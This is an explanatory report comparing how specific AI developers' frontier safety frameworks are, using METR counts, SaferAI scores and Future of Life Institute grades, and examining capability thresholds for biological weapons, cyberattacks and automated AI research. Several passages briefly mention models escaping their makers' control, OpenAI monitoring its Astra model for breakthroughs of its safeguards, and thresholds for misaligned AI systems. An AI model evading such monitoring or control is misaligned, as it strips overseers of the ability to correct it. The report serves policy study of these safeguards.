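# How specific AI developers' safety frameworks are: early publishers and late adopters compared

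## The frameworks, the Seoul promise and the two groups of developers

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about any it finds. Severe risks are risks of very large-scale harm, for instance from biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or a model that its makers can no longer control. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, came up with the idea in 2023 and recounts the history in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. By March 2025 twelve developers had one, under various titles such as Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework.

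Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted for governments and companies. The other nine developers published afterwards, most of them because they had promised in Seoul to do so. The main questions in comparing the two groups are whether the nine make less exact promises than the three and, if so, whether they lacked the means or the will to do better.

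### From test to decision

Most frameworks follow the same steps. The developer tests a model, and if the results reach a capability threshold, a described level of ability that requires stronger protection, the developer must add safeguards against misuse, theft or loss of control of the model. Someone then decides whether to proceed with the model.

All four links appear within a few pages of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2. Meta typically tests a version of the model that does not yet have its safety measures. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign a risk level (critical, high, or moderate and lower), which determines the security measures Meta must put in place before it considers deployment. For weapons, Meta defines the levels by uplift, which is how much the model adds to what someone attempting a harmful task could do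 without it. Reviewers then judge how much risk remains, and one of the two officers asks for more tests, demands more safeguards or approves the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, so the company had to put into practice safeguards that had existed only on paper. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI made Astra harder to use for harmful cyber requests, promised to monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards, and planned to release it to a limited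 group first.

OpenAI describes the last step most loosely. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. "May" is discretionary wording, like "as appropriate" or "where relevant", and leaves a developer free not to act.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

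On 21 May 2024 the two host governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The text lists the companies' commitments in eight numbered paragraphs, and each framework was to show how the company had met them.

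The companies promised to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment. They would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They would also describe the mitigations for keeping risk within the thresholds and the explicit process they would follow if a model reached one. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. The UK government put that promise near the top of its press release. The remaining commitments were to keep investing in all this, assign roles and sufficient resources, be publicly transparent about implementation, and explain how outsiders take part.

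The commitments left much of the substance to the companies, including the decision about what risks are intolerable. A company may base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or "other relevant risk factors". This list is broad enough to allow a marginal-risk clause, which judges a model's risk relative to what other available models already allow. Companies consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". They must explain how, "if at all", they involve governments, academics and the public, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so. The commitments set no standard for how hard a company must try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities during testing. They also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models trail the leaders could argue that none of its models are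 covered.

The text also did not provide for any penalty. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether it thought voluntary ones were enough. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

Companies were given this latitude because the science was unsettled. In 2024 nobody could have written a threshold for dangerous biological ability, for example, that every expert would accept. The preamble refers to "the evolving state of the science" and lets companies change their approach as long as they publish their reasons. One sentence near the end is firmer than the rest: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It doesn't specify who should be able to make that assessment, and the standard is very weak if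 only the company can.

A framework can therefore be thin for two reasons. The developer may have a capacity shortfall, meaning that it lacks the staff, expertise, money or established science to fill a gap. Or it may choose minimal compliance by design, leaving open a gap it could fill while still meeting the letter of its promise. The Seoul text permits both, and a reader who has only the framework cannot easily tell them apart.

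### Who has published

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a version it labelled beta. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates version 1.0 of its framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Among the later developers, Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) in the month of the Paris summit and a revised edition (2026) a year later. The file name of xAI's first draft (2025) is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is the fullest record of the other developers' frameworks.

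| Developer | Group | First framework | Current framework, version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early publisher | 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Early publisher | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Early publisher | 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
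| Magic | Late adopter | 2024, soon after Seoul | AGI Readiness Policy, no update listed |
| Naver | Late adopter | By March 2025 | AI Safety Framework, no update listed |
| Meta | Late adopter | By March 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, 8 April 2026 |
| G42 | Late adopter | By March 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, no update listed |
| Cohere | Late adopter | By March 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, no update listed |
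| Microsoft | Late adopter | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 |
| Amazon | Late adopter | By March 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, no update listed |
| xAI | Late adopter | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Late adopter | By March 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, no update listed |

"No update listed" means that METR's list showed no update as of December 2025, so Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver or NVIDIA may have revised their frameworks since. Meta's date is the date of *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post in which the company introduced version 2.

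OpenAI's framework is the least settled of the early publishers' frameworks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so that is the one to compare with the other developers' frameworks.

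Most of the published scores are for 2025 versions of the frameworks, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all issued new versions in 2026.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear in the table. On METR's list, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither company among its twelve publishers. The UK government added further signatories to its page on 7 February 2025. Of the later signatories on METR's lists, 01.AI and MiniMax had not published a framework, while METR has moved NVIDIA from the non-publishers to the publishers.

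### Why two groups, and where the line blurs

This report divides the developers this way because the early publishers wrote their first frameworks before any joint public promise obliged them to, while the late adopters had such a promise to meet, most of them by a set date. Meta, for example, described version 1.1 of its framework as "in line with" the commitments it had signed. xAI's first draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so when it appeared it covered nothing the company had built or was building. METR grouped the developers the same way. It had described the shared parts of the three early policies in August 2024, and in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* it asked whether the "nine additional policies" had the same parts.

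The two groups are not cleanly separated, however. Google DeepMind counts as an early publisher by only four days. All the early publishers also signed the commitments in Seoul (Google signed on DeepMind's behalf). When Google DeepMind (2025) released its second version, days before the Paris summit, it called the commitments an important step and said it hoped its update would contribute. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, published soon after Seoul and well ahead of the deadline, so it does not seem to have delayed as long as possible and then done the minimum. Closeness to the safety community is also a matter of degree. METR offers support to any frontier developer exploring such a policy and has written example drafts, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. Some late adopters, including G42, had this kind of help.

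The three companies that published early are also the ones close to safety researchers, so any difference between the groups could come from either factor, or from having had longer to revise (Anthropic has published nine versions). The comparison also leaves out the companies that signed the Seoul promise and never published a framework, so the late adopters give too favorable a picture of how well the promise was kept overall.

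The late group ranges from Cohere and Magic to Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which are among the richest companies in the world. This unevenness helps the comparison more than it hurts, because if Microsoft's framework has the same gap as Cohere's, lack of money is a poor explanation for Microsoft's.

### When a promise is specific

A framework is specific to the extent that an outsider could tell from its text what the developer must do and whether the developer did it. The twelve frameworks are often not specific enough for this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned responses are adequate, or determine whether it has kept its promises.

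Two invented sentences show the difference. One developer writes, "We will apply appropriate safeguards to models that may pose significant cyber risks." Another writes, "If a model breaks into three of our ten test networks without human help, we will not release it until an outside firm has tried for 200 hours to get past the model's safeguards and failed, and we will publish the firm's report on the day of release."

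No release could break the first developer's promise, because that developer decides afterwards what "significant" and "appropriate" meant. To check the other developer's promise, an outsider only needs to know how many networks the model broke into, what the firm found, and when the report came out. If the model crossed the threshold and no report is out by release day, anyone can see that the firm broke its promise. Real frameworks contain many promises of the vaguer kind. xAI's 2026 framework says that if keeping a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise a risk, "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Because it says "may", xAI could leave the system running without breaking its promise.

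Without specific promises to check, outsiders resort to asking the company whether it has implemented its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "substantially implemented", based on each company's own answer to a survey. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it recorded the extent of implementation as "not clear".

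Specificity measures whether outsiders can hold a developer to its text, not how safe the developer's models are. A specific promise can still be a bad one. If the invented example said "all ten" instead of "three of our ten", or two hours instead of 200, it would be just as easy to check but would protect almost nobody. Conversely, a developer with a vague document may test its models with great care.

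Some developers would add that too much precision is a mistake. Microsoft describes its 2026 framework as "flexible and durable", a set of processes that can include better tests as they mature, and Meta declines to commit to a fixed list of evaluations because the science is young. That is a fair reason not to name a particular test, which may be obsolete within a year, but a weaker one for being vague about who decides, by when, and what the public will see, because none of those depends on the science.

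Five points of comparison follow from the chain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller recent frameworks sometimes fall short on three of them: "quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

- Capability thresholds: does the developer describe the level of ability that triggers action closely enough for someone else to recognise it?
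- Elicitation, the effort made in testing, through prompting, tools or further training, to bring out the most a model can do: does the developer commit to a standard, given that a half-hearted test would show two broken networks out of ten and leave it owing nothing?
- Safeguards tied to thresholds: does reaching a given level oblige the developer to put particular protections in place, or to stop?
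- Decision authority: does the framework name the person or body that can approve a model or hold it back?
- Outside review: do people independent of the developer test the models, audit the safeguards or check that the developer has complied?

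## What outside scorers measured and how large the gap is

A simple way to compare the frameworks is to list the elements a framework should contain and count how many each one has. METR compiled such a list in December 2025, with nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), safeguards on deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of a model's capabilities during testing, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy.

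METR lists the developers that have each of nine elements, and adding these up gives a total for each developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine. Three of the nine late adopters, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, also have all nine, so they look as good as Anthropic by this count. Amazon has eight (it lacks conditions for halting development), Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. The late adopters average 6.9 elements. They most often lack elicitation, which is missing from five of their frameworks.

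This count misses most of the gap, because a framework gets the same credit for one sentence on a subject as for three pages. Amazon and xAI both count as having security for model weights. Amazon's framework describes its security in nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses, while xAI's 2025 text stated only that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards". NVIDIA counts as having conditions for halting development, but METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework, so it is unclear when the company would halt.

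### How SaferAI turned text into a score

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages it rests on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They released scores in 2025 and a revised edition in 2026.

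Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed this kind of grading in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, written when only four companies had published a framework. Their rubric has seven criteria, such as credibility, compliance and transparency, with 21 indicators to make them concrete and grades from A to F. They illustrated it with made-up grades and left it to others to grade real frameworks. They acknowledged that the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that all seven count equally although they surely don't matter equally, and that a grader might struggle to tell six quality tiers apart. SaferAI responded by asking about many specific practices and weighting each question.

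The 65 criteria cover four dimensions, each of which makes up a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: which risks does the developer look for, and how would it notice new ones?
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk does it accept, and which measurements would trigger which response? Capability thresholds belong here.
- Risk treatment: what safeguards does it promise, and how does it keep watching the model? This is also where SaferAI scores elicitation.
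- Risk governance: who decides, who advises, who audits, and what does the public learn?

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the matter, 25% means it addresses it partly and with few details, 50% means the information is adequate but has important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The criterion scores are then weighted and combined step by step.

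In the 2025 edition, SaferAI calculated Anthropic's risk identification score from three weighted parts. Anthropic scored 37.5% on classifying known risks (weighted 40%), zero on searching for unknown risks (20%) and 28.5% on risk modelling (40%). Risk modelling means working out how a capability could lead to harm. The weighted sum is 26.4%, which SaferAI rounds to 26%. On a few criteria, SaferAI instead takes the higher of two scores, so that a developer with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks by relying on strong outside ones.

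Scorers give fewer marks for a safeguard that a company "may" use than for one it commits to using, so the scores are a rough measure of specificity. But some criteria concern good practice more than exact wording, such as whether a company consults the public about how much risk to accept.

SaferAI scores only the framework itself. It ignores research papers and model cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. One reason it gives is that companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything would favour the larger ones. The other is that a model card records what a company did once, whereas a framework is supposed to bind the company every time.

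### The size of the gap

The table shows METR's count alongside SaferAI's scores. The overall and risk identification scores come from the 2025 edition, and the other two columns come from the revised one.

| Developer | Group | METR elements (of 9) | Overall, 2025 | Risk identification, 2025 | Risk analysis, revised | Risk treatment, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early publisher | 9 | 35% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
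| OpenAI | Early publisher | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | Early publisher | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| G42 | Late adopter | 9 | 25% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | Late adopter | 9 | 22% | 23% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | Late adopter | 9 | 19% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| Amazon | Late adopter | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | Late adopter | 6 | 17% | 22% | 21% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | Late adopter | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
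| Magic | Late adopter | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Naver | Late adopter | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | Late adopter | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% |

The six frameworks that contain all of METR's elements score from 19% to 35% overall. Among the rest, having more elements doesn't always mean a higher score. Magic has more than xAI or NVIDIA but scores lower than both.

The three early publishers average 29%, nearly twice the nine late adopters' average of 16%, a gap of about 13 points. The revised edition lowers Anthropic's score to 34%, G42's to 24% and Meta's to 21%, but both averages stay the same after rounding. Small companies such as Cohere and Magic lower the late adopters' average only slightly. The richest late adopters, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, average 19%.

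The two groups differ most in risk treatment, which covers what a company says it will do about a dangerous model. The early publishers average about 35% on this dimension and the late adopters 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI score far above everyone else, while xAI scores only 5%. The difference is smallest in risk analysis, where the averages are about 23% and 15%. Even the highest score on that dimension, OpenAI's, is only 28%. Meta scores 27%, and xAI ties with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

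The groups also overlap. G42 and Meta both score above Google DeepMind, which at 20% is closer to the average late adopter than to OpenAI. Google DeepMind only narrowly counts as an early publisher, and moving it to the late group raises the early average to 34% and the late average to 17%. Most of the apparent difference between early publishers and late adopters is therefore a difference between two companies and the other ten.

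Even those two score far below what existing provisions would allow. SaferAI calculated that a framework combining the best provision any developer has on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The early publishers' average is 25 points below this peer ceiling, so as a group they are closer to the late adopters than to the ceiling.

The gap between the median score and the ceiling, which is the score a developer would get by borrowing every good idea, varies by dimension. The ceiling is 75% and the median 20% in governance, 54% and 21% in risk treatment, 47% and 16% in risk identification, and 39% and 17% in risk analysis. SaferAI suspects that governance can draw on precedents from older industries, while parts of risk analysis need methods that people are still developing.

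### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies in six domains, including safety frameworks. Five of the nine have a framework, and their grades in that domain were B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI. On the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0, the early publishers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) average 2.3 and the late adopters (Meta and xAI) about 1.4. The gap is about one full letter grade, although two companies are a small sample of late adopters.

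A panel of seven outside experts graded companies for the index. They read a file of evidence on each company, graded the domains closest to their expertise, and could weight each indicator as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades. According to its summary, the panel found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The panel praised Meta's analysis of threats but considered its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

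The panel's grades don't independently confirm SaferAI's scores, because the Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for this domain from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, though it left the grading to the panel. Panel members also considered more than the text of the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, but their dedicated safety teams helped both get a D-, one step below xAI's grade.

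The index puts Google DeepMind one step above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta one or two points ahead. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's tracker of how AI companies work to avert catastrophic risks, shows a much wider gap, with Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Its last update was in September 2025.

The scorers disagree mainly because they measured different things. AI Lab Watch covers many safety practices that never appear in a framework, and a company can do a great deal of safety work while promising little of it in writing. SaferAI's ranking also changed when its method did. Its first ratings, in 2024, counted everything the companies had published, and TIME reported that Google DeepMind was rated "weak" and Meta "very weak". The following year SaferAI scored only the frameworks, and Meta moved ahead of Google DeepMind. Meta's score had risen from 14% to 22%, according to MLex's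 *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). The change of method doesn't fully explain Meta's improvement, however, because Meta had also published its first framework in the meantime.

The two companies' frameworks have different strengths. Meta scores higher on risk analysis (27% against 21%), largely because it names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment (27% against 20%). These differences nearly cancel out, so Meta's small overall lead must come mostly from risk identification and governance. This fits the panel's criticism that Google DeepMind lacks clear decision-making authority and any mechanism for audits. SaferAI also suggests that when a company has a large safety team but a weak framework, the team may lack the influence to shape the company's public promises, and so may not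 have much influence over its decisions either. If this speculation is right, a framework's text is some evidence of how the company behaves.

SaferAI's ranking is the relevant one for comparing how specific the companies' promises are, while AI Lab Watch is a better starting point for finding out which company handles its models more carefully.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores reflect the judgement of a few people. For the 2025 edition, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth, governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the results, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained.

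The weights make it possible to estimate how much a different judgement would change a developer's score. One of the heavier criteria is how well a framework covers the risks known from the literature. It makes up 5% of the total (half of 40% of a quarter), compared with about 1.5% for the average criterion. If the scorers had given a developer 75% on it instead of 50%, the overall score would have risen by 1.25 points. That is more than Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in the revised edition, so the order of those two means little. Mistakes alone would account for the 13-point gap between the groups only if the scorers had made about ten errors of that size in favour of each early publisher.

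Comparing the two editions gives another estimate of the scoring error. Meta's score for risk analysis fell from 30% to 27% and OpenAI's rose from 25% to 28%, although SaferAI was scoring the same two documents. The team may have changed its mind or adjusted its criteria, but in either case a margin of a few points within one dimension seems realistic. Errors that are all in the same direction would be harder to detect. For instance, scorers who like the vocabulary of safety researchers might favour the companies that employ the most of them, and review by like-minded colleagues would not correct for that.

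A more basic limit is that SaferAI checks whether companies have made commitments but doesn't judge the quality of those commitments. It therefore leaves out something close to what Alaga and colleagues call credibility, which is whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. A company may also fail to follow its framework. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI acknowledges that its ratings could encourage companies to write better documents without changing anything else.

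The low percentages are less informative than the differences between developers, because they depend heavily on the scorer's criteria. SaferAI took its criteria from a model of risk management that its researcher Siméon Campos and colleagues had put together from practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking, as well as from newer practice in AI. Those older industries have had decades to learn from their accidents, and no AI developer comes close to their standard. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored the safety policies of six companies against an easier standard, a list of practices that the British government had recommended, and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. Two years later SaferAI gave them 35% and 18%, although their documents should have been more developed by then. Anthropic led Amazon by a fairly similar margin in both assessments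 (24 points and 17).

SaferAI also had a stake in one of the results, because it had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third, ahead of companies many times its size. The scorers were not necessarily lenient, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally write the kind of text SaferAI considers good. SaferAI's help to G42 can't explain the gap between the groups, because removing G42 lowers the late adopters' average from 16% to 15% and slightly widens the gap. But it does weaken the evidence that the groups overlap. Of the two late adopters that beat Google DeepMind, one is G42 and the other is ahead by a margin that a single judgement could erase.

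SaferAI's scores also predate the 2026 revisions, so OpenAI is the only early publisher whose scored framework is still in force. The Future of Life Institute's panel used evidence up to 3 June 2026, which included the versions Google DeepMind and Meta published in April but not Anthropic's latest revision or xAI's current framework. The panel members, who could weigh this newer evidence as they liked, still placed all three early publishers above Meta and xAI. Several reviewers added that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause.

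## How concretely capability thresholds are defined

In what Anthropic calls an if-then commitment, a company commits to stronger protection if a model reaches a capability threshold. Outsiders can hold the company to that commitment only if they can tell when a model has reached the threshold.

A concrete threshold for weapons capabilities specifies whom the model helps, what it helps them do, what the developer compares their performance with, how much difference the model has to make, and which test measures that difference. An invented example of a complete threshold is: "In a trial with 200 biology graduates, those using the model finish our planning exercise at least twice as often as those using only a search engine." Anyone who saw the trial results could work out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

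### Seven thresholds for biological weapons

The table breaks down the biological-weapons thresholds of seven developers. For developers with several levels, it shows the one about people without expert skills. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR collected the rest in December 2025. OpenAI's text is still in force. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta revised their frameworks in 2026, but their rows show the 2025 wording that SaferAI scored. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

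| Developer and version | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 ("High") | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
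| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out "reference scenarios", not described in the threshold | A world without generative AI | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 ("High") | Someone of medium skill, for example with a science education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" |
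| Meta, version 1.1, 2025 | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Succeed at the complex laboratory work behind known weapons of medium impact | Any other way of getting there ("uniquely enable") | Enough to carry out the scenario |
| Amazon, first version, 2025 | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | "Material uplift" |
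| G42, first version, 2025 | An individual with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the seven threshold definitions includes a test or a score that would count as crossing the threshold, so the table has no column for tests.

All seven developers give some description of the person a model would help, but their categories differ. A chemistry graduate is a "novice" under OpenAI's framework and medium-skilled under Microsoft's, but probably has too much training to count as a beginner under G42's. A model that could guide graduates but not beginners might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not G42's. Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources, such as money, rather than by their skill.

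Developers are vaguest about how much help a model must give to meet a threshold. "Meaningful", "significant" and "material" could each apply when a model raises the success rate in a trial from 10% to 15%, or only when it raises the rate to 60%. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it unclear even which capability OpenAI's High biological threshold refers to.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the compliance document it published in May 2026, repeats the wording of the High tier and adds examples of what a model at that level would do. Such a model's answers would resemble a conversation with an expert, contain things a non-specialist would struggle to find online, and help the person fix what went wrong. These examples are easier to picture than "meaningful counterfactual assistance". OpenAI also writes that the tiers quantify what a model can do, but the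 biological tiers contain no numbers.

The most complete biological threshold is the one for new weapons that Anthropic revised in May 2026. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, "otherwise" means with the best AI models of 2023, "a small number" means hundreds, for instance, and the weapon must be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. These footnotes give Anthropic and an outside expert who had tested the model a shared definition to use in arguing about whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic still names no test, and its threshold for known weapons, which matters for many more potential attackers,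 has none of these footnotes.

The early publishers define their capability thresholds no more exactly than the late adopters do. Amazon describes the person, the task and the baseline about as fully as OpenAI does. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons omits the same details as Microsoft's, and Google DeepMind's is harder to apply than either because it depends on scenarios it does not describe.

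### How the baseline can change the answer

Suppose a developer ran a trial in which science graduates attempted a planning exercise that experts had designed as a proxy for the real task. Ten out of 100 succeeded using only the tools available in 2021, 28 succeeded with a rival company's freely available AI model, and 30 succeeded with the developer's own new model.

OpenAI would compare 30 successes with 10 and decide whether the extra 20 were "meaningful". Google DeepMind's 2025 wording leads to the same comparison, but someone would then have to convert the successes into expected harm and judge whether it was severe. Amazon compares its model with public research and existing tools. If the rival's model counts as an existing tool, the difference is two successes, which hardly seems "material". Anthropic, Microsoft and G42 give no baseline for this threshold, so their wording supports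 either reading, and the same trial could put the model over the threshold or well under it.

Meta's 2025 framework made the result depend most on what other companies had done. It based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios. If a model reached the critical level and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would stop development. In the trial above, Meta's model would not have reached that level, because the rival's model offered nearly the same help.

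This means a model can be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. If one company releases a model that can take a small group of amateurs through a complete attack, and Meta finishes a model with the same ability a month later, Meta's model isn't critical, although it would have been had Meta finished first. If every developer used the same condition, only the first release would ever count, because each later developer could point to the models already released. SaferAI warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

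A reasonable argument for Meta's condition is that a company deciding whether to release a model should consider how much difference the release would make. If attackers can already get the help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents very little harm and keeps it from everyone who would have used it well.

But the argument depends on the alternative staying available. The rival might fix its safeguards or withdraw its model after Meta's is already out. Two sources are also harder to police than one. And under a company's own framework, the company that wants to release will normally be the one judging whether the rival's help is equivalent. The condition may make economic sense, but it requires an outsider to evaluate two models instead of one.

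Fixed baselines avoid this problem. OpenAI's baseline, the tools of 2021, will not change when competitors release new models. OpenAI does consider novelty when choosing which risks to track (SaferAI lists "net new" among the criteria that OpenAI and Meta use), but once it has chosen a risk, the baseline stays fixed. The disadvantage is that as ordinary software and public knowledge improve, more models will count as a large step up from 2021, and eventually the threshold may no longer separate worrying models from the rest. A developer could then set a later date and explain why, and outsiders would at least be able to see the change.

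The uplift levels in version 2 of Meta's framework (April 2026) also need a baseline, so it matters just as much there whether that baseline is fixed or changes with what is on the market.

### Cyberattacks and automated research

Thresholds for cyberattacks vary more than those for biological weapons, and some of the most concrete ones come from late adopters. Magic, a small coding company, uses three tests of a model's effect in its 2024 policy. The first is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new zero-days (security flaws that the software's makers don't know about) or break critical infrastructure. The second is that a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The third is access to a major government's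 classified information. Magic calls its levels illustrative, and "substantial" is as vague as anything in the table, but the first two tests include specific numbers.

Meta's 2025 text describes the target as a company network with all its software up to date and multi-factor authentication switched on. For undiscovered flaws, Meta requires that finding them would take expert human teams a month or more on average. By contrast, METR quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 cyber threshold as sufficient uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. G42 refers to powerful operations against "unsecured or secured targets", which covers every target.

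Anthropic has the highest overall score but no cyber threshold. In 2025 it listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, and said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The four thresholds in version 3.4 of its framework cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and G42, all late adopters, have at least some kind of written cyber threshold.

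A seemingly minor condition can change which systems cross a threshold. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic all have a threshold for a system that can take over the work of AI researchers, but their cost conditions differ. Google DeepMind (2025) requires the system to do this at roughly comparable cost, Microsoft (February 2025) at a fraction of human labour costs, and Anthropic (July 2026) at no more than five times the cost. A system that replaced every researcher at three times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably neither of the others. Anthropic's threshold is therefore more cautious, which readers can tell because the company gave a number.

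### Frameworks without a threshold

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The three without them belong to Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, all late adopters.

Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. METR reports that it includes a schedule for evaluations and conditions for halting deployment. The framework does not specify what level of capability would cause concern.

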